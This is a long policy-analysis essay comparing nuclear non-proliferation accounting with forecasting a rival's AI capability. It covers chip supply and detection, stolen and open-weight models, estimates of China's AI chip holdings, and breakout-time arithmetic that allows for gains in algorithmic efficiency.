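|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Scarce because it is hard to produce | Scarce because few factories can make the best ones | Scarce only while the owner keeps them secret | Estimate how long the scarcity will last |
| Supply-chain concentration | Several makers of most controlled equipment | One company at some steps | A copy needs no supply chain | Supply is easier to estimate before the rival makes its own chips |
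| Detectability | Radioactive | Not radioactive, but large data centres draw a lot of power | A file | Expect to miss small shipments and copied files |
| Measurability | Weight and enrichment level | Number and speed | Size and training compute, which do not fix capability | Add tests of models to the count of chips |
| Consumed by use | Yes | No, though chips age | No | Estimate a rate of output |
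| Civilian demand | Large for reactor fuel, small for weapons-grade material | Very large for the same chips | Very large for the same models | Purchases reveal little about intent |
| Ease of copying | Cannot be copied | Very hard to copy | Almost free to copy | Allow for theft and publication |
| Threshold | Physics sets a minimum, convention the working figure | No fixed number | No fixed level | Date every threshold and revise it |

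#### Scarcity and supply

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials that only some places have, whereas AI has no equally "excludable" input, meaning one that suppliers can keep from others. American analysts in the late 1940s held a similar belief about uranium, and the Soviet test of 1949 proved them wrong. Uranium ore is easier to find than the means to enrich it. The bottleneck for both uranium and chips is largely a manufacturing process, which a determined rival can eventually learn.

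The supply of chips is, if anything, more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export controls. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. According to AI Frontiers, TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while Nvidia dominates design.

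AI Frontiers nevertheless calls this dominance temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, and it cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China. The disagreement is mostly about timing. As long as a few companies make nearly all the best chips, their sales records give analysts a good starting point for estimating the legal supply. A five-year forecast also requires an estimate of what the rival's own factories will produce by then, which those records don't show.

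#### Detection and measurement

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that border officials can detect, and many inspection methods depend on matching that radiation to the known properties of the material. Sastry and colleagues accept that chips are harder to find at ports because they have no such signature, but note that a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. An analyst who misses the shipments might therefore still find the data center.

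Inspectors who return to an enrichment plant after a gap can measure the uranium to see how far the operators have enriched it. At a data centre they can count the chips again, but the chips look the same whether they trained a secret model or served customers in the meantime, so inspectors would also need trustworthy records of how the chips were used. Sastry and colleagues warn that even a visit to count chips might expose other secrets, and that current methods of monitoring what the chips are doing are probably too intrusive for states to accept.

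Compute is considered easy to measure, and this is one of the main attractions of using it to govern AI. But while an enrichment level of 90% indicates both how much work the operators have done and what they could use the uranium for, a figure of 10²⁶ FLOP indicates only the work. Two developers who use that much compute can end up with models of very different ability, depending on their methods and data.

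#### Repeated use and civilian demand

A bomb uses up its fissile material. Before the strikes of 2025, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for nine or ten bombs, and making them would have exhausted the stock. But 10,000 chips that finish a training run in 116 days can start another the next day and complete three in a year. The right estimate for chips is therefore a rate, as it is for centrifuges.

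The centrifuge comparison fails in one respect, because a bomb-maker no longer needs centrifuges once the uranium reaches weapons grade, while a trained model still needs chips to run. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both when the rival could finish training and how much work the finished model could then do on the rival's hardware.

Klyman and Piliero emphasize civilian demand. They argue that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to weapons grade or separating plutonium, and that this clear line between civilian and military use helps the United States pursue nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and a tool for writing business emails could also produce disinformation.

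The line between civilian and military nuclear work is less clear than is sometimes claimed. The same centrifuges make reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium, and France separates plutonium from spent civilian fuel. Still, governments had good reason to be alarmed when Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, because a power programme doesn't need uranium that enriched. No purchase of chips is as revealing. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, so most large orders for chips have an ordinary commercial explanation. An analyst who looks for a weapons programme in such orders risks repeating the mistake over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

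#### The threshold

Physics sets a lower limit on the material a given bomb design needs, and the IAEA's working figure has stayed at 25 kg of uranium-235. A figure for compute could not stay fixed while training methods kept improving. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. If the 25 kg figure had fallen at that rate, it would have been about 3 kg after two years, and a rival could have reached it without adding centrifuges.

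There is also less agreement on where to set a threshold for AI than for fissile material. AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of AI rises continuously with performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. A forecaster who uses a compute threshold should therefore state which capability it represents and the date of that estimate.

### Stolen and published weights

AI differs most clearly from fissile material in that model weights can be copied. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. History suggests that a bomb design alone is often not enough, because a state still needs the fissile material. Soviet spies took secrets from the American bomb project, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Someone with moderate expertise and a copy of a model's weights, by contrast,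 can skip the training.

The saving is very large. A model that uses all of its trillion weights performs about two trillion operations for each token (a word or part of a word), one multiplication and one addition per weight. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or two seconds on one chip from the earlier example at full speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as 50 billion such answers.

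The closest nuclear equivalent to stealing model weights would be stealing finished weapons-grade uranium, which would let the thief skip enrichment. But the uranium thief would have only the amount taken, and the owner could discover it was missing. A thief who copies weights can make as many further copies as he likes. SecurityWeek noted in its 2024 report on the security of model weights that an intruder can leave the original unaltered, so the owner may never know. The basic method of nuclear accounting, comparing what is there with what should be, cannot detect this kind of theft.

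#### Protection against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security. It also estimates which kinds of attacker could use each method, from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped state agencies. RAND describes the weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they embody its investment in data, algorithms and compute.

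The highest level, Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states. In 2026, engineers were still working out what this would require. That year, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first revision of a standard for data centres, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed purpose-built facilities for running models, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Both describe designs, so a forecaster can't infer from either that a company has achieved such protection.

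Public evidence of actual theft is thin. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He added that such access would let Beijing steal models at any time. A former employee may know how lax staff vetting is, but his percentage is a personal judgment about the presence of spies and does not establish that China has the weights of a leading American model.

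eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, which requires a model's answers but not its weights. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects such claims.

The lack of a proven theft should reassure a forecaster only slightly, because a theft could easily go unnoticed. She could handle this uncertainty by giving two estimates. Suppose the evidence about chips suggests that a rival is two years from a capability, and she puts the chance that it already has a stolen copy of a model with that capability at 20%. Averaging the two cases gives about 19 months, which matches neither case. It would be more useful to tell an official that the rival probably needs two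 years but may need only the time to set up the stolen model.

#### Publication

Developers can also give weights away. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can run an "open-weight" model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor it, and can remove its safeguards. Klyman and Piliero stress that nobody can recall such a model once it has spread. Further training on dangerous data can cheaply undo its safeguards.

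Publication of a model's weights is easier to observe than theft. A forecaster can download the model on the day of its release, test it and record the date from which every rival with enough chips could have had the model's capabilities.

Model weights flow in both directions between the United States and China. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot acknowledged that the model trailed the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI but claimed that it matched or beat some leading closed models on certain tasks, CBS News reports. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. If governments follow that advice, a forecast for a third country with few chips may depend more on what American and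 Chinese companies publish than on anything that country builds.

### What a thief still lacks

A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the two-terabyte file from the earlier example takes 25 of them, and running it takes somewhat more. A rival with 10,000 H100s could hold at most 400 copies at once, although each copy could handle many requests. A company with a million H100s could hold 40,000. Both would have equally capable models, but the company could do about a hundred times as much work with them.

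A few copies of a stolen model might be enough for one attack on one well-defended network, so the thief's shortage of chips gives little protection against that danger. The number of copies matters a great deal if the concern is a country that automates a large part of its research. Forecasters should therefore estimate how many copies a rival could run as well as what the model can do, just as nuclear planners distinguish between material for one bomb and material for ten.

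The thief also lacks much of the knowledge needed to produce the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect this knowledge, defines it as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The weights reveal some of it, but much of the rest is spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff. Without it, the thief is left with an aging model while the developer moves on to a better one. A model that can do AI research could supply part of the missing knowledge, so the thief's disadvantage may shrink as models improve.

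Stolen knowledge and stolen weights affect a forecast differently. A copy of the weights immediately brings the rival to a fixed level of capability. A method that halves the compute needed for training shortens the rival's 116-day run to 58 days, and halves later runs too if it continues to work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think theft or leakage of such insights could save an adversary years of progress.

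Such knowledge is also harder to guard than a file on a secure server. An employee can, for example, accidentally give away an idea at a conference. The study lists 44 ways for such knowledge to leak. The experts consulted rated human intelligence gathering and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including the weakest.

Having nuclear equipment often revealed little about a country's ability to use it. Libya left centrifuge parts in their packing crates, and Iraq failed to turn uranium it already had into a bomb. Using model weights takes less know-how, because a rival that buys chips can run a finished model without understanding how its developers made it. The nuclear lesson about know-how therefore applies mainly to whether the rival can build its next model.

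### The critics and the replies

Most published criticism of the comparison concerns institutions. In May 2023 OpenAI suggested that AI might need something like the IAEA, and nuclear specialists were among those who objected. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that it is much less clear how AI could cause a catastrophe than how nuclear weapons could, and that states will not act together until they agree on what the danger is. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also stresses that private companies dominate AI and that it is intangible, which makes it hard to safeguard the way inspectors safeguard nuclear material. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, think the parallel distorts the debate about regulation.

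Part of this criticism does not apply to forecasting, because an analyst can estimate a rival's capabilities without any international agreement. Stewart's point about unclear routes still applies. If nobody can say which capability leads to catastrophe, the analyst does not know which capability's arrival to forecast, and a precise count of chips will not help her choose.

Klyman and Piliero want policymakers to rely less on containing the technology and more on rules of behaviour. They cite the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which limited what ships did near each other but not which ships a country could have. They suggest that its provision for advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres could be adapted to large training runs. They accept that chips limit who can build the most advanced models, so on their view an estimate based on chips is useful until a developer releases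 a model, and then loses most of its value for that model.

An AI Frontiers article goes further and rejects the non-proliferation framework altogether. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. But the article also accepts that export controls give the controlling country some time before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues, on the opposite side of the debate, reach a similar view. They argue that because methods and hardware keep improving, controls may influence when others get a capability more than whether they do. A breakout estimate is meant to measure how long competitors will take to catch up, so a forecaster could accept the article's whole case against an IAEA for AI and still have good reason to count chips.

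Sastry and colleagues defend the analogy partly by pointing to the results of nuclear controls. They credit the controls with some of the low rate of proliferation since 1945 and regard the regime as proof that governments can manage a sought-after dual-use technology. Hymans, as the previous section described, thinks export controls were too weak before the 1990s to explain why weapons projects slowed down. If he is right, the nuclear record supports controls on chips less than Sastry and colleagues suppose, because bad management explains much of the low proliferation that they attribute partly to policy. Forecasters could not count on similar delays at well-managed AI companies.

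Hatz (2025) gives the broadest defence of the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She accepts most of the differences that the critics list but denies that they make the comparison useless. She says it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic competition, helps them avoid policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also argues that the differences can be instructive, because researchers learn something about AI when they discover why a successful nuclear policy would fail for it.

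Hatz's sample is biased towards that conclusion. She included only works that set out to derive insights from the nuclear domain, and excluded those that discussed the analogy but made no recommendations for AI. Researchers who saw no point in drawing lessons from the nuclear domain were therefore unlikely to qualify. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but weaker evidence of whether it improves their judgment.

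Her defence also covers less than a forecaster needs. A policy researcher can learn from a failed parallel, but a forecaster who calculates a number from one will get the number wrong. Someone who treats chips as uranium will report that an embargo has blocked a rival when it has only slowed the rival down. The differences are useful to forecasters who adjust their calculations for them. For example, since weights have no close nuclear equivalent, forecasters should follow model releases and laboratory security as closely as chip shipments. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker that points in this direction. Baker argued that states could reduce the problem of verifying AI agreements to a level they had managed in nuclear arms control, provided that they concentrated on hardware and developed the technical methods in advance.

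## Counting a rival's AI chips

Nuclear inspectors audit a plant by taking the stock it declared at the last check, adding what has arrived, subtracting what has left, and weighing the material on site to see whether the figures agree. An analyst counting China's AI chips has no declaration to check and no stock to weigh. She can only add up the chips that have probably reached Chinese companies through each channel she knows of, so her total may miss chips that arrived another way.

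ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, counts China's AI chips up to about the end of 2025. It includes chips that were bought legally, smuggled in, or made in China, as well as chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. Parts that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled before export controls took effect need separate treatment because many are already in finished chips and could be counted twice.

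### Legal imports

Legal purchases are the easiest to count, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk takes most of its unit figures from the database behind *AI chips*, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from financial reports and company disclosures. ChinaTalk estimates that legal purchases total about 463,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

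Before the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Chinese companies bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips, to stay within the new limits, and sold China about 240,000 of them before Washington restricted those too a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. China bought almost 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025, and they make up three-quarters of its legally imported chips but less than half of those chips' total computing power.

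In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. From January 2026 the Commerce Department considered applications case by case, and capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

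The sales figure covers the whole Hopper family of chips, so it cannot be converted directly into a number of H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At an assumed $25,000 each, the waiting chips would cost $15 billion, six times the quarter's reported sales. Nvidia may have booked some of these sales earlier or not yet booked them. An analyst would include the waiting chips in China's total when counting American approvals, but not when counting installed hardware. If Beijing lets them in, they will add more compute than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count.

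### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known early estimate of chip smuggling. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips would have supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, and 10% at the median estimate.

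Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first looks at exports, starting with the alleged smuggling cases of 2024 and 2025, which together involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two of these cases, concerning the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the total. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

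The export-side estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the dealer-side estimate has a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the same chips and news reports appear in both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch assumes that journalists and prosecutors have found about 25% of the smuggling, a figure based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 375,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million. A single new case can also change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. Its total for both years is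 452,000, well inside Epoch's range.

Customs records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. That fits the middle of the range better than the bottom, although trade statistics also differ for legitimate reasons.

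### Chips made in China

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House subcommittee that China could produce at most 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips that year (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Private estimates were far higher. An analyst at Mizuho Securities forecast shipments of 700,000 (TechNode, *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges*, 2025). The Wall Street Journal reported planned deliveries of more than 800,000, according to the market research firm TrendForce. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, projected 805,000 (The Decoder, *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*).

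The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats 800,000 units as a "very aggressive" assumption for Huawei's 2025 output, double the highest public estimate. Later work favours the higher figures. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI also put that year's output at 800,000, but this too is a modelled estimate, and Huawei has published no count to check it against.

Part of the gap may come from what each side counted as Chinese production. When investigators took apart a 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea. If Kessler meant chips that China could manufacture without foreign parts, his figure might have been reasonable, but it would still have been a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies were about to receive.

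SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million TSMC dies by getting around the controls. Each 910C contains two dies, so an analyst who mistakes a die count for a chip count doubles the total. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* (2025), for example, reports a target of 600,000 910Cs and another of up to 1.6 million dies. If Huawei loses 20% in packaging, as Epoch assumes, 2.9 million dies would make about 1.16 million 910Cs, or roughly 890,000 H100-equivalents.

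Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the dies and supplies them with data. Epoch estimates that Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect, enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips. The dies and memory resemble a stock of uranium feed already in the country. Adding these parts to the total for finished chips would count many of them twice, because Huawei had used much of the stock by the end of 2025. Epoch thinks the remaining memory and memory smuggled in 2025 could support another 430,000 910Cs, or about 330,000 H100-equivalents, and expects Huawei to use it up in 2026.

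For dies made in China, analysts must also estimate the yield, the share that work. Mizuho put it at about 30% for the 910C. At 60%, the same wafers would produce twice as many chips, so an analyst who knows exactly how many wafers a factory processes can still get the number of chips wrong by a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon have enough capacity and that memory would become the bottleneck instead.

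ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have made 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei supplied 701,000 of them, and nine smaller companies supplied the rest. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million units in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Chinese companies had made in all previous years. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents.

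However, a straight-line projection of Huawei's growth would be unreliable, because only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million units use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, it would produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American export rules have generally allowed. ChinaTalk estimates that they can reach about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It estimated a range for each known project, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The most important known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none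 would say.

The supply of chips for rent gives only a very loose upper bound on how many a rival is renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent. Chinese customers did not rent all of them, but without customer records, an analyst can't tell how far below 9 million the actual number was.

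The distance between China and data centres abroad seems to matter little for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that chips in those data centres are much use for such runs, because signals take too long to travel between them and China, but chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre. A reader's comment under the article raises a more plausible obstacle, which is that China restricts sending user data abroad.

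Another reason to list rented chips separately is that a foreign government can cut off access to them. Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the Trump administration moved on 16 November 2026 to restrict chip sales to overseas data centres that could give Chinese companies remote access. An estimate of what China could do during a confrontation with the United States should probably exclude most rented chips.

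### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch converts a chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C does not support that number format, so Epoch uses its 16-bit speed instead and divides by the H100's 989 trillion. TechNode's figure of 800 trillion makes a 910C worth 0.81 of an H100, while ChinaTalk's totals imply 0.77. Factors that the conversion ignores make a much larger difference.

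**Memory.** A chip running a model must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits how many users it can serve. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic speed, but its memory is fast enough that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 when estimating capacity to run models would raise China's legal imports from 463,000 H100 equivalents to about 1.7 million. By contrast, half of the units Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026 are 950PRs, whose slower memory suits them mainly to processing prompts.

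In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results over their interconnect, but an H800 counts as a full H100 even though its links are slower. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by joining up to 8,192 of them in one system. Chips far apart in the system have to share connections, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows them down.

AI chips rarely reach their rated speed, and the share they reach, called utilisation, depends heavily on software. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Chinese developers ordered Nvidia chips in large numbers even when they were weakened to comply with export controls. If Ascend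 chips achieved half the utilisation of Nvidia's, Huawei's 701,000 H100-equivalents would provide about as much usable compute as 350,000 H100s.

In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. An analyst therefore needs at least two ways to convert chip counts into capacity, one for training and one for running models, and a rival's position may differ greatly between the two.

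### A worked total

The table combines ChinaTalk's figures with Epoch's higher estimate for smuggling. All values are in thousands of H100-equivalents, up to about the end of 2025.

| Line | Low | Middle | High | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395 | 463 | 570 | 175 |
| Smuggled chips | 290 | 660 | 1,600 | 1,310 |
| Made in China, including from stockpiled dies | 560 | 904 | 1,100 | 540 |
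| **Chips in China** | **1,245** | **2,027** | **3,270** | **2,025** |
| Rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| **Total** | **1,845** | **3,053** | **5,070** | **3,225** |

Smuggling causes the most spread in the estimate, about 41%, and renting causes 37%. With ChinaTalk's own range for smuggling, renting would cause slightly more spread than smuggling. Better data on legal imports would hardly narrow the estimate, since legal imports cause only 5% of the spread.

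The low total assumes that every line is near the bottom of its range, and the high total that every line is near the top. If the errors are unrelated, they should partly cancel, and a 90% range would be closer to 2.4–4.3 million. ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8–4.8 million. Those limits are the sums of its low values and its high values, so the range is probably wider than necessary. None of these ranges accounts for doubts about whether H100-equivalents are the right measure.

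Several cross-checks give similar figures. In a companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second ChinaTalk writer estimated 2.8 million from the computing that China's AI models seem to need. He had not seen his colleague's result, but he says his own method involves more guesswork and accepts that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Epoch's explorer of chip imports, released in October 2026, estimates that about 10% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. Two million H100-equivalents is also 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, though the two calculations share much of their data.

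The closest thing to a Chinese declaration is a figure in a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article. The comment cites a government speech claiming that China's AI compute reached 1.59 million petaFLOP per second by the end of 2025. If that is 16-bit speed, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is within the estimated range for chips in China, but if it is 8-bit speed, it equals only 0.8 million, below the low estimate. An inspector who received such a declaration would ask which precision it used and then check the figure on site.

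### The error compared with nuclear accounting

Before the strikes of 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about nine bombs. If that estimate had been as uncertain as the one for China's total compute, the range would have been about 266 to 732 kg, enough for five to fifteen bombs. The IAEA's estimate was more accurate because its inspectors had access in Iran that they have since lost.

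Chip counts also leave out the subtractions made in a nuclear account. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, although some of the A100s date from 2020. And no one can check the total arrivals against a physical count.

An analyst could instead add up the chips in each data centre, but this method misses even more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that its dataset captures only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. Estimating the total therefore means multiplying by five to ten, and the correct factor for China may differ from the one for the rest of the world. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch's figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because too little is known about its plans. Satellite pictures and power records may reveal some of the missing sites, but the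 analyst would still have to establish which chips are inside.

### How firms divide the chips

A national total includes more chips than any one project has available. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as the middle estimate for all the chips in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's total at about 5 million, close to the high estimate for everything China owned or rented.

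*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, or at most 200,000 H100-equivalents out of 20 million. A published figure for one training run, such as DeepSeek's reported cost, doesn't reveal how many chips a company has. The group argues that progress depends on how much compute a single project can use, so China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did. On the middle estimate, a state project that took control of half the chips in China would have about a million H100-equivalents, five times DeepSeek's share, without importing or making any new chips.

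Pooling the chips would be harder than a simple total implies, because they are of many types, in many buildings, and software written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Huawei's without extra work. For a big training run, the capacity of the largest site matters as much as the total. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

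Companies also need chips to serve their users. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research (including training). If Chinese companies did the same, about a million of the H100-equivalents in China would be available for research, spread across many firms, and DeepSeek would have at most 100,000 of them. This split can also change within days when a new model attracts more users than expected.

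## Turning computing power into an AI breakout time

From a chip count, an analyst can work out how much computing a rival could do in a day. To get to a date, she also needs to know how much computing it would take to train the system she is worried about. If she had that figure, the calculation would be as short as the one for centrifuges:

time = required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

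An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 40% is a plausible utilisation for a large training run, so a rival with 500,000 H100-equivalents could do about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29 days, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP about 19 months.

Errors in the inputs produce equally large errors in the answer. If utilisation is only 20%, the wait rises from 19 months to 38, and if the rival has a million chips, it falls to nine and a half. The number of chips may also change during the wait. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing an American national project could buy if it spent the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year today. At Epoch's figure of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, one year's budget would buy the equivalent of 5.4 million H100s, enough to finish the 10²⁸ FLOP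 run in 54 days. Building the data centres and power supply would take much longer than that, and China could not turn money into chips at the same rate while export controls hold.

### Waiting for better methods

The division assumes that the rival starts today and sticks to today's methods. But algorithmic efficiency has been rising, and a project that faces a long run may finish sooner if it starts later. Suppose that better methods divide the compute requirement by g each year, and let T be the length of the run in years with today's methods. A project that waits t years before it starts will finish after

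t + T·g^(−t) years

Delaying the start by a week leads to an earlier finish as long as it shortens the run by more than a week. If T ln g is greater than 1, the best starting time is t = ln(T ln g) / ln g; otherwise, the project should start at once. A run begun after the best delay lasts 1/ln g years, however large the task. For g = 3 that is 11 months, so a project trying to finish as early as possible should not begin a run longer than that.

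| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Best wait | Shortest time for 10²⁸ FLOP | Shortest time if improvements also help a run in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19 months | 19 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 6 | 7 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 30 | 6 months | 9 months | 7 months |

These figures are illustrations that assume 500,000 chips, and nobody has shown that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough for any particular dangerous capability. The last column assumes that the project can apply each new method as soon as it appears, without restarting training. Some improvements, such as extra training on well-chosen examples, allow this, but a new network design usually requires a new run. The true minimum is probably between the last two columns.

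Waiting does nothing for the smaller run. Even if g were 30, a month's delay would take only about a week off 29 days.

When waiting to start leads to an earlier finish, an error in the chip count matters less than the basic division implies. Doubling the chips then shortens the total time by ln 2 / ln g years, or about four and a half months for g = 6 and two and a half for g = 30. If methods are improving fast, miscounting the chips by a factor of two may therefore put an estimate off by a few months, and using the wrong value of g may put it off by more.

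### Where the efficiency rates come from

The three values of g correspond to published estimates, which differ mostly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the lowest. It uses more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023 to estimate how the compute needed to predict the same text equally well changed over time. The compute needed halved about every eight months, which means it fell nearly threefold a year. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time puts g between 1.8 and 5.3.

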